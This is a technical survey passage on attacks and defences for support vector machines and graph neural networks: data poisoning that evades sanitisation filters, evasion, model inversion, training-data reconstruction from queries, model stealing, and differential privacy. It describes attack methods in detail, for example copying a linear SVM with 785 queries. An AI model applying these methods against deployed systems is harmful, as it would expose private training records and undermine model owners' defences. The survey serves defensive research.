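Other filters, known as data sanitisation, remove points that lie too far from the rest of their class. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied two of them. Let μ_y be the mean of the class with label y and μ₋y the mean of the other class. The sphere filter keeps a point x if

‖x − μ_y‖ ≤ r,

and the slab filter keeps it if

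|(x − μ_y)·(μ_y − μ₋y)| ≤ s.

The sphere defence limits a point's distance from its class mean in every direction, while the slab defence limits it only along the line between the two class means, where moving a point does most to make the classes hard to tell apart. Both take little computation, since they need only the class means and one distance per point.

Instead of trying one attack after another, Steinhardt and colleagues calculated a limit on the damage from any attack that passes the filter. Let the attacker add εn points to n clean ones. The argument has three steps:

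- The loss on new data is close to the average loss on the clean training data.
- That average cannot exceed the total loss on clean and poisoned points together, divided by n, because losses are never negative.
- Training chooses the model with the smallest total. The total therefore cannot exceed what any other model θ would have incurred on the same points.

For every model θ, this gives the bound

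U(θ) = (average clean loss of θ) + ε × (largest loss of θ on any point the filter accepts).

Suppose a large clean dataset has half its points at (1, 0) with label +1 and half at (−1, 0) with label −1. Training minimises the average hinge loss over weight vectors of length at most 1. The model w = (1, 0) has no clean loss. With a sphere of radius 3, the accepted point with the largest loss under this model is (2, 0) with label −1, where the loss is 3. If ε = 0.03, the bound is 0.09. Every misclassified point has a hinge loss of at least 1, so no attack can make the SVM misclassify more than 9% of the clean points. A slab that keeps each class on its own side of the midpoint lowers the largest loss to 1 and the bound to 3%.

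An algorithm searches for the model with the lowest bound, U. At each step it finds the accepted point with the highest loss, then adjusts the model to reduce U. The points it collects form an attack, and with a convex loss the damage from this attack approaches the bound as the dataset grows. The defender therefore learns how much damage poisoning could do and roughly how an attacker would cause it.

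The bound assumes that the training data represent the test data well, that the filter doesn't remove clean points that matter much to the model, and that the loss is convex. The earlier test point at (1, 3) breaks the first assumption because it resembles none of the training points, so the bound doesn't cover it. The third assumption excludes the ramp loss, and is needed because an attacker might otherwise trap training in a bad local minimum. The calculation also needs the clean data, so it can help a designer compare defences but can't certify a model whose training data may already contain poison.

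Steinhardt and colleagues first gave the filters the true class means, which a real defender would not know. Even with 30% poison, no attack they tried pushed the error above 4% on MNIST digits 1 and 7 or on the Dogfish photographs, where the proven limits were 7% and 10% respectively. Gradient ascent on the test loss did less damage than their own attack, apparently because it got stuck in local maxima. But on IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%. The filters constrained the attacker little there because the data had 89,527 word features, many of them irrelevant.

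Most of the computation goes into the bound. Each step solves a constrained optimisation problem for each class, and word counts make the problem harder because they must be whole numbers. The IMDB dataset was too large for the solver, so the researchers allowed fractional counts and rounded the results.

A real defender has to estimate the class means from data that may contain poison. With 30% poison, the attacker could shift the means enough to rotate the slab and let in points that the original filter would have removed. The error rose to 40% on the MNIST digits and 22% on Dogfish. With 5% poison or less, the attacker could not move the means far enough, and both datasets remained safe.

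### How poisoned points pass the filters

A year later the same three researchers tested five filters against attackers who planned for them. Each filter removed the most suspicious 5% of each class.

| Filter | Points it removes |
|---|---|
| L2 (the sphere) | Far from the mean of their class |
| Slab | Far from that mean along the line between the classes |
| Loss | Badly fitted by a model trained on all the data |
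| SVD | Far outside the data's main directions of variation |
| Nearest neighbour | Far from their fifth-nearest neighbour |

The attackers evaded the nearest-neighbour filter by concentrating poisoned points in a few places, so that each point had close neighbours even if the whole group was far from the clean data. This also helps against the SVD and loss filters, because a group of identical points pulls the fitted model towards itself. Koh and colleagues proved that if the filter accepts a convex region for each class, an attacker can use copies of just two points, one per class, to produce any SVM that many different poisoned points could produce. A defender could delete exact duplicates, but an attacker can add a little random noise to make the copies differ.

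The L2 and slab filters are harder to fool this way because they rely on the class means, which 3% poison barely moves. Against these filters, the influence attack projected the poisoned points back inside each filter's limits after every gradient step. It was slow because each step required estimating how the trained model would respond.

A faster method is to pick "decoy" weights that would cause many test errors, then look for points that would make training produce those weights. In the worked example, the attacker might want w = (1, −0.4). An attack point at height u with the maximum weight of 0.1 changes the second component of w to −0.1u, so u must be 4. This takes one line of algebra instead of a long ascent. Because the attacker knows the final model in advance, they can also choose points that the model will fit well, which the loss filter will keep. Koh and colleagues used decoys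 in two attacks. The KKT attack, named after the optimality conditions it solves, works as in this example. The min-max attack repeatedly adds the point with the highest loss under the current model, among those with a low loss under the decoy.

They tested all three attacks on linear SVMs with 3% poison, or about 124 emails added to Enron's 4,137. The errors below were measured under the filter that worked best against each attack.

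| Attack | Enron test error | IMDB test error | Time to reach 17% error on Enron |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9% | 11.9% | |
| Influence | 18.3% | too slow to run | 286 minutes |
| KKT | 22.5% | 27.8% | 27 seconds |
| Min-max | 23.7% | 29.2% | 28 minutes |

The filters have some effect. A version of the older gradient attack with projection, but without the other improvements, never raised the Enron error above 10%. The improved influence attack did not appreciably affect the MNIST digits 1 and 7. The loss filter also limited the damage considerably when the attackers were wrong about the defender's loss function or training method. In the main tests, the attackers knew both, as well as the clean training data and the test set.

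Koh and colleagues also tried attacks that copy real examples and change only the label. These were fast but much weaker, so an attacker facing a filter gains a lot by choosing the features as well.

In these tests, stronger regularisation, which corresponds to a smaller penalty C, generally made the SVM more vulnerable when the defender used the L2 filter. This is surprising because a small C limits the weight of each training point, which might be expected to protect against poison. Koh and colleagues explain that a heavily regularised model is less able to fit both the clean and poisoned points, so it fits the clean points worse.

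### Datasets that resist poisoning

To test their explanation of why some datasets resist poisoning even without a filter, Suya and colleagues measured three quantities along the clean SVM's weight vector: the distance between the class means, the spread within the classes, and the width of the region where the attacker may place points. They then divided the first by each of the other two. Datasets with high ratios should be hard to poison.

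| Dataset | Error before attack | Rise with 3% poison, in percentage points | Distance ÷ spread | Distance ÷ region width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 against 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Adult (census records) | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron without the emails nearest the boundary | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

A low error before the attack does not mean that an SVM is hard to poison. The SVM made almost no mistakes on the filtered Enron data, yet that dataset was the easiest to poison, while the error on Adult was high before the attack and barely rose. The ratios predict the damage much better, although Suya and colleagues caution that they have shown only a correlation.

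This also suggests that sanitisation works by shrinking the region. On Enron, the sphere and slab filters together raised the ratio of distance to region width from 0.01 to 0.11, but barely changed the ratio of distance to spread. The attack then raised the error from 3.2% to 28.8%, compared with 2.9% to 34.8% without the filters. The smaller region helped a little, but the classes still overlapped. Suya and colleagues propose learning better features, which could move the classes further apart.

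Tests on MNIST digits alone are weak evidence for a defence. Curie has only been tested on these digits, so it is unclear whether it would protect a spam filter.

### Newer poisoning defences

In 2018 Koh and colleagues wrote that adversarial training had no counterpart for poisoning. *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (2025) proposes one, called FLORAL. It generates false labels during training, rather than altered inputs, and teaches the model to cope with them. The paper says that FLORAL, unlike earlier filters, makes no strong assumptions about the data or the attacker. However, it deals only with false labels, and the most damaging attacks on the Enron and IMDB datasets also chose the features.

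In *A Behaviour-Informed Approach to Mitigate Data Poisoning Attacks for Machine Learning*, Paracha (2025) argues that research has concentrated on deep learning and neglected older models, especially those with more than two classes. The thesis presents SecureLearn, a defence that combines a data filter with a form of adversarial training. Paracha tested it on random forests, decision trees, naive Bayes classifiers and neural networks against three poisoning attacks, including a new one that exploits outliers.

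With 20% poison from the outlier attack, random forests kept a recall of at least 84%, meaning they still found at least 84% of the members of a class on average. Neural networks kept a recall of at least 97% under all three attacks. Naive Bayes did much worse on MNIST, where its recall fell as low as 57%. The defence lowered accuracy by about 3% on average. These results do not cover SVMs. The attackers also had limited knowledge and abilities, so the results don't show how SecureLearn would fare against an attack like min-max.

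SVMs with several classes need protection against poisoning. Koh and colleagues ran the min-max attack on an SVM that classifies all ten MNIST digits, and 3% poisoned data raised its error from 7.5% to 13.7% even with the loss filter in place.

### Narrower kernels against evasion

Filtering the training data does nothing against evasion. Han and Rubinstein recommend a narrower RBF kernel (larger γ), a defence that needs no extra training step. In their tests on digits and spam, they changed each input using at most 30 steps of gradient descent.

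| Task | γ | Accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, turn a 3 into a 4 | 0.01 | 99.5% | 100% |
| MNIST, turn a 3 into a 4 | 0.125 | 99.5% | 14.8% |
| Spam, pass as legitimate | 0.2 | 91.3% | 41.8% |
| Spam, pass as legitimate | 100 | 91.4% | 13.3% |

The computing cost is higher than for a linear SVM, since experiments with RBF kernels took more than ten times as long.

A descent may fail because the narrower kernel has moved the boundary too far from the input for a small change to cross it, or because the attacker has no useful slope to follow, even though the boundary is just as close. The second case can be seen in an RBF SVM with one support vector at 1 in the malicious class and one at −1 in the legitimate class. By symmetry the boundary is at 0 for every γ, so an attacker starting at the malicious support vector always has the same distance to travel. But the slope of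 the score at that point falls from about 0.075 when γ = 1 to less than 10⁻¹⁵ when γ = 10.

Han and Rubinstein's own experiments with ten digit classes point to the same explanation. An SVM with ten classes computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. Ordinary gradient descent lowers the top score, but with a narrow kernel it often lowers the runner-up too, so the prediction never changes. They therefore designed an attack that lowers the ratio of the top score to the runner-up. At γ = 0.5, ordinary descent fooled the SVM about 24% of the time and the new attack 100% of the time. The total change to the image was about the same as in the successful ordinary attacks. The narrow kernel had therefore made evasive images harder for ordinary descent to find, but an attacker could still reach them without changing the image more.

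The ratio attack works best when both scores are positive. On USPS, a set of digits from envelopes, the runner-up's score was always negative, and the success rate rose only from 38% to 71%. With two classes, one score is always the negative of the other, so the ratio is fixed at −1 and has no slope. The attack alone therefore does not show that the two-class results in the table are illusory. But those results come from one kind of search, and a defender would need to test other kinds, such as an attack through a smoother substitute SVM, before trusting the results.

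Attacks through substitute models work reasonably well with ten classes. Han and Rubinstein trained RBF SVMs on separate sets of MNIST images and used one to attack another, and the attacks succeeded 65–72% of the time. All of these SVMs had the same narrow kernel, which did not prevent inputs made to evade one SVM from evading another.

### Retraining on evasive inputs

Adversarial retraining, or adversarial training repeated over several rounds, is meant to move the decision boundary. Meyers, Löfstedt and Elmroth (2024), in *Massively Parallel Evasion Attacks and the Pitfalls of Adversarial Retraining*, tested it on kernel SVMs using artificial data with two classes that a straight boundary could separate. They ran many attacks in parallel with different step sizes and limits, and looked for inputs that the SVM misclassified with more than 99% confidence.

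Retraining did not reliably prevent such errors, and it reduced accuracy on ordinary inputs. It also required a lot of computation. The number of kernel computations needed to train a kernel SVM grows at least with the square of the number of training points. If each round of retraining doubles the training set, it quadruples that number, and the fifth round needs about 1,000 times as many computations as the original training.

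The attacker in these tests had a lot of freedom and could move every feature at once by up to one standard deviation. Meyers and colleagues defend this limit by arguing that such changes would not look suspicious in numerical data. Retraining might work better than it did here for PDF files or emails, where many features are hard to change without breaking something.

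## Confidential training data in released support vector machines

A hospital that has trained an SVM to detect cancer may want to share it with other hospitals but keep its patients' records private. With a kernel SVM, it usually cannot do both, because the released file must include the support vectors, which are complete training records that the model uses to score new inputs. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), made this point in a 2019 statement, reprinted as Wired-Gov's *Privacy attacks on AI models*. Anyone who receives the file can read those records without an attack.

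### The records in the file

In *Truth Serum*, Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) trained SVMs on 2,000 images from two classes of Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images. With a polynomial kernel, the SVM had an average of 176 support vectors, about 9% of the training data. Support vectors are atypical records that lie near the boundary, inside the margin or on the wrong side, so the hospital's file might include a healthy patient whose test results looked like cancer. Removing the names would not help much if the results were unusual enough to identify the patient.

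With a linear SVM, the hospital can avoid this problem by combining the support vectors into the weight vector w and releasing only w and b. For images of 784 pixels, the release contains 785 numbers, regardless of the number of training records.

The weight vector still reveals some information about the training data. The SVM trained on points at −3, −1, 1 and 3 has w = 1 and b = 0, so the edges of its margin are at −1 and 1. Someone who knows the classes were separable can infer that a training point lies on each edge, but learns almost nothing about the two outer points. With more features, each edge is a line or a plane, and a support vector could be anywhere on it. Some software saves the support vectors even when the kernel is linear, so the hospital should check what its file contains.

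### Working back to a missing record

In their 2014 chapter, Biggio and colleagues outlined how an attacker might invert a released SVM. The attacker knows the training algorithm, the released parameters and every training record except one. They guess the missing record, train an SVM on the known records plus the guess, and compare the result with the released SVM. They then move the guess in the direction that reduces the difference, and repeat. If w* is the released weight vector and w(x_c) is the one obtained from the guess x_c, the attacker could minimise

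J(x_c) = ½‖w(x_c) − w*‖².

The slope of J depends on how the trained SVM changes when one training point moves, and the equations for the 2012 poisoning attack already describe that change.

That attack's worked example had ten points at (1, 0) with label +1, ten at (−1, 0) with label −1, and C = 0.1. Suppose the attacker knows these twenty records but not a twenty-first, which is at (1, 4) with label −1. The released weight vector is (1, −0.4). The attacker guesses that the unknown record is at (1, 1), which would give a weight vector of (1, −0.1). The slope of J in the vertical direction is −0.03, so a descent step of size 50 moves the guess up by 1.5, to (1, 2.5). Each step halves the remaining vertical distance to 4, so the next two steps reach 3.25 and 3.625.

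The attacker recovers the second coordinate but not the first, because the weights of the twenty known points adjust to keep the first component of w at 1. Any missing record from (0.6, 4) to (9, 4) would give exactly the same SVM. The search can also return the wrong answer, because a record at (1, 10) produces the same weight vector, (1, −0.2), as one at (1, 2). If the missing record is a reserve point, the attacker learns only that it lies outside the margin.

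Biggio and colleagues wrote that nobody had explored practical privacy attacks on SVMs, and they did not test this one. It assumes the attacker knows all the records but one, which few real attackers would. The assumption is useful mainly for judging defences, since a defence that works against such an attacker also works against anyone who knows less.

### Reconstructing records from scores

Eleven years later, Barzilai, Margalit and colleagues (2025) carried out a much more practical attack in *Querying Kernel Methods Suffices for Reconstructing their Training Data*. They recovered training images just by submitting inputs and reading the model's scores, without knowing any of the other records or seeing the model's parameters.

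The simplest example has a single support vector on a line. Suppose the score is α exp(−(x − s)²), where the attacker knows neither the weight α nor the record s. The attacker can recover both with two queries. If the score is 0.0092 at x = 0 and 0.1839 at x = 1, dividing the first by the second gives about e⁻³. This ratio equals e^(1 − 2s), so s = 2 and α = 0.5.

With many support vectors, the attacker can no longer solve the equations by hand. They start with n random guesses x̂ᵢ and weights α̂ᵢ, submit m queries zⱼ, and use gradient descent on both the guesses and the weights to minimise

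(1/m) Σⱼ (Σᵢ α̂ᵢ k(zⱼ, x̂ᵢ) − g(zⱼ))².

For a model with several classes, they average this over the classes. The queries need no labels, so the attacker can use any large collection of similar images.

Barzilai and colleagues proved that, for many common kernels, the scores contain enough information to recover the records exactly. Let d be the number of features. If there are at least as many guesses as training records and more than n(d + 2) random queries, then with probability 1 any solution that matches all the scores must include every training record with a non-zero weight. For 500 colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels, d is 3,072 and the threshold is about 1.54 million queries. They suspect that far fewer would be enough when the model returns a score for each of several classes.

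The attack was tested on models trained with 500 photographs of faces from CelebA, a public set of celebrity pictures. The targets were SVMs and kernel regression, which has the same kind of score as an SVM but minimises squared error. The tests used the Laplace kernel, which resembles the RBF kernel but does not square the distance. A face counted as matched if the training image and a reconstruction were each other's nearest neighbours, and as high quality if the two images were also structurally similar.

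| Model | Faces matched | Matched with high quality |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel regression, Laplace | 81.2% | 57.0% |
| Kernel regression, RBF | 57.4% | 40.4% |
| SVM, Laplace | 25.0% | 1.8% |
| SVM, RBF | 50.8% | 3.4% |

A match alone is weak evidence of recovery, because a blurred face can still be closer to one training image than to any other. By the stricter measure, the attack recovered only 17 of the 500 faces from the RBF SVM and 9 from the Laplace SVM. The theorem guarantees that a perfect fit reveals the records, but gradient descent may not find such a fit.

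These low figures may rise. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, Barzilai and colleagues found no clear difference between SVMs and kernel regression. They also improved the attack on kernel regression in ways they did not report for SVMs. When they restricted the guesses to images that a pretrained generator could produce, the share of high-quality faces from the Laplace model rose from 57% to 78.6%. Using 700 guesses instead of 500 for 500 CIFAR-10 photographs raised the share recovered from 81% to 97%. All the attacks ran on a single graphics processor.

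A service that returns only labels would withhold the numbers this attack needs. Reconstructions from a Laplace kernel got worse when the kernel was very narrow or very wide, but such kernels tend to make poor classifiers.

### Climbing the score

The best-known inversion attack, published by Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart in 2015, is older and simpler. It starts with an arbitrary input to a face recognition system and repeatedly changes the image to raise the system's confidence that it shows a particular person. Veale, Binns and Edwards (2018), in *Algorithms that remember*, report that skilled crowdworkers could use the resulting picture to pick the person out of a line-up with 95% accuracy.

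Barzilai and colleagues point out that this kind of attack produces a typical example of a class, not an actual training record. The difference hardly matters in face recognition, where each class is one person, but it matters a great deal for a cancer detector, where a typical example of the class "cancer" doesn't correspond to any particular patient. De Cristofaro (2020), in *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning*, adds that some inferences of this kind may be impossible to prevent. If a model has learned that a visible trait is associated with a genetic disease, anyone can apply that fact to a person who was never in the training data.

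Gradient ascent on the score of a linear SVM reveals only the weight vector w, because the slope is the same everywhere and the search continues to the edge of the allowed region. A kernel SVM can reveal more. For example, if an RBF SVM has one support vector at 1 in the positive class and one at −1 in the negative class, its score is highest at 2.31 when γ = 0.1, at 1.03 when γ = 1, and almost exactly at 1 when γ = 10. As γ increases, the kernel narrows and the peak approaches the training record. A narrow kernel also makes the score nearly flat elsewhere, so gradient ascent has to start close to a record to find it. The narrow kernel that Han and Rubinstein recommend as a defence against evasion therefore makes records harder to find by this method, but any peak an attacker does find matches a record more closely.

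### Copying the model through queries

Some attackers want the model rather than its training data. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2023), in *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*, reviewed more than 100 papers on model stealing and defences against it. The earliest dates from 2005, but most have appeared since 2016. The targets include SVMs with linear, quadratic and RBF kernels.

A linear SVM that returns its scores is easy to copy. If the attacker submits an input of all zeros, the score is b. An input with a 1 in one position and zeros elsewhere gives that position's weight plus b. With 784 features, the attacker recovers the whole model exactly in 785 queries. De Cristofaro puts the price of commercial image classification at $1 to $10 per 1,000 queries, so the copy would cost less than $8. At the same prices, the 1.54 million queries in the reconstruction theorem would cost between about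 $1,500 and $15,000.

Returning only labels makes copying harder, but Oliynyk and colleagues report that attackers have sometimes produced nearly identical copies from labels alone. The attackers train a substitute model on their own inputs and the returned labels. If the substitute is a kernel SVM, its support vectors are the attacker's records, not the hospital's, so a stolen copy does not necessarily expose any patients. The most common defences add noise to the answers or monitor the queries. Many of these fail against an attacker who knows how to fool them, or work only under specific conditions.

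### Poisoning to expose other people's records

An attacker who can add training data can increase the leak. Tramèr and colleagues added 200 images with flipped labels to their 2,000 clean ones and retrained the SVMs. The figures are averages over five trials and count only clean images.

| SVM | Clean support vectors before | Clean support vectors after |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 121 | 512 |
| Polynomial kernel | 176 | 642 |

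The false labels make the classes overlap, so the SVM can no longer keep most points outside the margin and many ordinary images become support vectors. The polynomial SVM's file would then contain 32% of the clean images instead of 9%. The increase for the linear SVM matters only if its owner releases the support vectors, because the owner could instead release a single weight vector, which does not contain them.

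The attackers supplied about 9% of the training data and did not try to hide the false labels. A filter such as Curie might remove many of these points, but Tramèr and colleagues did not test their SVM attack against any filter.

They also proved that an attacker can use a single poisoned point to learn whether a particular person's record was in the training data, even if the owner releases only the weight vector of a linear SVM. Suppose the training data contain a point at (−1, 0) with label −1 and one at (1, 0) with label +1, and C is large enough that the SVM allows no violations. The attacker wants to know whether the data also contain (3, 4) with label +1. Without a poisoned point, the weight vector doesn't reveal this, because the boundary and its margin of 1 on either side are the same with or without the record.

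The attacker now adds the point (3, 5) with label −1. If the target record is present, the boundary has to pass through the narrow gap between the two points, and the margin reaches only 0.31 to either side. If it is absent, the margin reaches 0.78. This distance is 1/‖w‖, so the attacker can tell whether the record is present from the length of the weight vector, which is 3.2 if it is and 1.28 if it is not.

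The proof requires separable classes, a target on the outer edge of its class, and an attacker who knows everything else in the training set. In data with many features, almost every record is on the outer edge, but the other two conditions are much harder to meet in practice.

### Adding noise to the weights

Differential privacy limits all these attacks on individual records, because its guarantee holds even when the attacker knows or has poisoned the rest of the data. *Learning in a Large Function Space* (Rubinstein, Bartlett and colleagues, 2009) showed how to train a differentially private SVM. The method trains an ordinary SVM and adds random noise to each weight before release. The difficult part is working out how far a single record can move the weights.

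Suppose every record has norm at most κ, and an extra feature with constant value 1 replaces the offset b. Let P be the training objective on one dataset, with solution w, and let P′ be the objective after one record changes, with solution w′.

1. The term ½‖w‖² makes the objective curve upwards around its minimum, so P(w′) − P(w) is at least ½‖w′ − w‖².
2. P and P′ differ only in the loss on the changed record. Going from w to w′ changes any record's score by at most κ‖w′ − w‖, and the hinge loss changes no faster than the score. Counting both the old and the new version of the record, P(w′) − P(w) can exceed P′(w′) − P′(w) by at most 2Cκ‖w′ − w‖.
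3. Since w′ minimises P′, the difference P′(w′) − P′(w) is zero or negative. Therefore ½‖w′ − w‖² ≤ 2Cκ‖w′ − w‖, and ‖w′ − w‖ ≤ 4Cκ.

With F features, the sum of the absolute changes in the weights is at most √F times this length, or 4Cκ√F. The method therefore adds independent Laplace noise to each weight, with scale

s = 4Cκ√F / ε.

The probability density of releasing a vector v is proportional to exp(−Σⱼ |vⱼ − wⱼ| / s). Replacing w with w′ changes the exponent by at most ε, so the density changes by a factor of at most e^ε, as differential privacy requires.

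The constant in the bound is larger than necessary. Applying the first step to P′ as well as P would halve both the bound, to 2Cκ, and the noise.

### What the noise does to accuracy

For images with 784 pixels, scaled to length at most κ = 1, and a budget of ε = 1, the noise at C = 1 has scale 112, since √784 = 28. This noise changes the score of an image of length 1 by about 158 (one standard deviation), while the margin reaches only from −1 to 1, so the released SVM would be useless.

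At C = 0.0001 the scale falls to 0.0112. Biggio and colleagues give a bound on the resulting error. With probability 1 − δ, no score will be wrong by more than

8CκΦ√F (F + ln(1/δ)) / ε,

where Φ is the largest absolute value a feature can take. With Φ = 1 and 95% confidence, this comes to about 17.6, still far outside the margin. A slightly tighter version in the original paper gives 12.2.

The bound is very loose, so it does not prove that the private SVM is inaccurate. It covers an input whose 784 features are all 1 or −1, with every sign chosen so that the noise adds up. Such an input has length 28, but the images have length at most 1. For a fixed image of length 1, the standard deviation of the error is about 0.016. Even the worst image of that length, chosen after seeing the noise, would have an error of roughly 0.44.

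More seriously, a small C also shrinks the scores. Each record adds at most C to the length of w, so with n records no score can exceed Cn.

| Training records | Largest possible score at C = 0.0001 | Standard deviation of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.016 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.016 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.016 |

The noise is larger than any score with 100 records, but it might hardly matter with 10,000. Rubinstein and colleagues divide C by the number of records in their version of the SVM, so the noise falls as the dataset grows. A small C has another drawback, however. Koh and colleagues found that it generally made SVMs easier to poison when the defender used a distance filter.

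A single unusual record can also increase the noise. If it is ten times as long as the rest, κ and the noise both rise tenfold unless the owner shortens it first. Veale and colleagues make a similar point about outliers in general and note that people with unusual records may need protection most.

### Private kernels and other places for the noise

Adding noise to the weights αᵢ of a kernel SVM would not keep the training data private, because the released file would still contain the support vectors, which are training records. Rubinstein and colleagues avoid releasing the support vectors by approximating the kernel. For an RBF kernel, they draw D random vectors from a distribution that depends only on the kernel, and replace each input with 2D cosines and sines computed from these vectors. They then train a linear SVM on the new features and add noise to its weights. They release only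 the noisy weights and the random vectors, so the file contains no training records.

A close approximation needs many random vectors. By their analysis, halving the allowed error in the scores multiplies D by at least 16. The scale of the noise grows with √D, so it would rise at least fourfold. They also proved that no method can both match the ordinary SVM very closely and provide very strong privacy, although Biggio and colleagues note that the proof relies on unrealistic training sets.

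Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate (2009) instead add the noise to the training objective, as the dot product of w and a random vector, and then minimise the result. The data partly counteracts this noise, because w moves less in directions where the training loss curves steeply. Biggio and colleagues call the early experiments very promising. But the method needs a smooth loss function, so it can use the hinge loss only if the corner is rounded off first.

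*Differential Privacy for Functions and Functional Data* (Hall, Rinaldo and Wasserman, 2013) adds noise to the whole scoring function by adding a random smooth curve or surface to it. This suits a hospital that answers queries instead of releasing a file. If the hospital added fresh noise to every answer, each one would use up part of the privacy budget, and 1,000 answers at ε = 0.1 would add up to ε = 100. With noise in the function, the hospital uses the budget once and can answer any number of queries.

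### Whether a released SVM is personal data

European data protection law gives people rights over their personal data, and companies have generally assumed that it does not cover trained models. Veale and colleagues argued in 2018 that the law may cover models that an attacker can invert. They compared such models to pseudonymised data, which are records with the names removed that someone could link back to people using extra information. The law explicitly treats pseudonymised data as personal data. In the *Breyer* case, the EU's Court of Justice decided that the same party need not hold both the records and the extra information.

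The legal test is whether anyone is reasonably likely to identify a person, considering the cost, the time and the available technology. A model's legal status therefore depends partly on how well attacks work. Veale and colleagues knew of no documented inversion attack outside research and warned against overstating the danger. A kernel SVM is a simpler case because it contains some of its training records. SCL's *AI and Data Protection*, a legal summary of the ICO's guidance, concludes that anyone with access to such a model has a subset of the personal data, and that storing or using the model counts as processing.

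If a model is personal data, its owner has new duties. Passing on an invertible model without a legal basis would probably count as a data breach. A company that receives one might have to publish where it came from. People could also ask the owner to erase their data from the model, which normally means retraining it. For an SVM, the retrained classifier differs only if the erased record was a support vector. Veale and colleagues are less sure about the right to object, which might allow one person to block all use of a model trained on data from thousands of people.

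Regulators have since accepted part of this argument. In *Debunking data protection myths about AI*, the UK regulator, the ICO, rejects developers' claim that models store no personal data and therefore carry no data protection risk. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, took the view in Opinion 28/2024 that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous and that regulators should decide case by case (EDPB, 2024). For a model to count as anonymous, it must be very unlikely that anyone could identify the people whose data trained it, or extract their data through queries, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *EDPB issues Opinion on use of personal data in AI models*.

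A kernel SVM with identifiable patients among its support vectors fails this test as soon as the hospital releases the file. Keeping the file secret and only answering queries may not be enough, since Barzilai and colleagues recovered some recognisable faces from scores alone. A linear SVM with noisy weights is much more likely to pass, but its owner would still have to show that the privacy budget and the number of training records make extraction very unlikely.

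## Gradient attacks on graph models from 2018 on

An attacker who poisons an SVM moves a record through a continuous space. In a graph, the attacker can change only the connections between records. From 2018 on, researchers developed ways to choose these changes, usually with gradients.

### What changes when the attacker edits edges

An edge is either present or absent, so the attacker has to choose which edges to add or delete. Cora has about 3.7 million pairs of nodes, and a budget of 5% of its edges allows 271 changes. There are more than 10^1,200 ways to choose them, so nobody can try them all.

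In a two-layer GCN, flipping one edge can also change the prediction for every node within two steps of either end, so an attacker can change a node's prediction without altering that node's own features or edges.

The distinction between poisoning and evasion is also less clear. A GCN usually trains on the whole graph, including the nodes it will later classify, so a false edge at a test node is also false training data.

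### What a gradient gets wrong about an edge

Most gradient attacks treat an edge as if it could have any weight between 0 and 1. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) gives the usual approximation of how much a flip changes the loss, which is the slope of the loss with respect to that edge, multiplied by +1 for an insertion or −1 for a deletion.

Suppose a node averages its own feature, 1, with that of its one neighbour, also 1. The attacker adds a neighbour with feature −3 by an edge of weight a. The average becomes

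(2 − 3a)/(2 + a).

At a = 0 the average is 1 and the slope is −2, so the predicted value for a full edge is −1. The true value is −1/3. The sign still flips, so the attack works, but the predicted change is 1.5 times the real one.

If a node averages d values, counting its own, the slope overstates the effect of a new edge by a factor of (d + 1)/d. That factor is 2 for an isolated node and 1.1 for a node with nine neighbours. The slope understates the effect of a deletion. Removing the neighbour with feature −3 again raises the average by 4/3, but the slope at a = 1 gives only 8/9. In this simple model, an attacker who ranks changes by slope will overrate new edges at nodes with few neighbours and underrate deletions.

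### Nettack

Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, avoided this error by calculating the effect of each edge exactly, though on a simplified model. They designed their attack, Nettack, to make a GCN misclassify one chosen node. Its objective is the log-probability of the most likely wrong class minus that of the correct class, which is positive when the attack succeeds.

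The simplified model drops the ReLU from a two-layer GCN, so its class scores are

Â²XW,

with the two layers' weights merged into one matrix W. The attacker trains this model once on the clean graph and then keeps W fixed. To score a flipped edge, the attacker needs only the target's row of Â², and Zügner and colleagues derived a formula that updates each entry of that row in constant time. Nettack computes the objective for every allowed change, makes the best one, and repeats until it has used up the budget. It can also change node features. There it does use gradients, which are exact because the scores are linear in X.

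Zügner and colleagues limited the number of changes to the target's number of neighbours plus two. They also required the distribution of neighbour counts to stay almost the same, and allowed new features only if they plausibly occurred together with the node's existing ones.

In each of five random splits of the data, they attacked 40 nodes that the simplified model had classified correctly. They then trained an ordinary GCN on the altered graph. The table gives the share of targets that this GCN classified correctly on Cora-ML, a version of Cora with 2,810 nodes, and on a network of political blogs.

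| Attack | Cora-ML | Political blogs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 93% |
| Nettack | 1% | 6% |
| Changes chosen by gradient | 3% | 41% |
| Random edges to other classes | 61% | 36% |
| Nettack, editing only at five neighbours | 67% | 86% |

On Cora-ML, choosing edges by gradient worked almost as well as exact scoring, but on the blog network it did worse than choosing edges at random. Zügner and colleagues compared the gradients with the actual changes in the objective and found that some gradients had the wrong sign. They concluded that gradient methods are not optimal for discrete data.

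### Metattack

Nettack's changes are chosen without accounting for their effect on training, although they still work after the model is retrained. Zügner and Günnemann (2019) accounted for this effect in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*. Their attack, Metattack, aims to raise the model's error over the whole graph after it has trained on the altered graph.

The 2012 SVM attack faced the same problem and solved it with the SVM's optimality conditions. Metattack instead differentiates through the training steps. If each step changes the weights θ by

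θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − α ∇L_train(θₜ, A),

then every θₜ is a function of the adjacency matrix A, and the chain rule gives its slope. Take a model with one weight that predicts θa for a node whose correct value is 1, where a is the weight of an edge. With the loss ½(θa − 1)², a starting weight of 0 and α = 0.1, two steps of training give θ = 0.2a − 0.01a³. At a = 1 the trained weight is 0.19 and its slope is 0.17. An attacker who treated θ as a constant would miss this part of the edge's effect.

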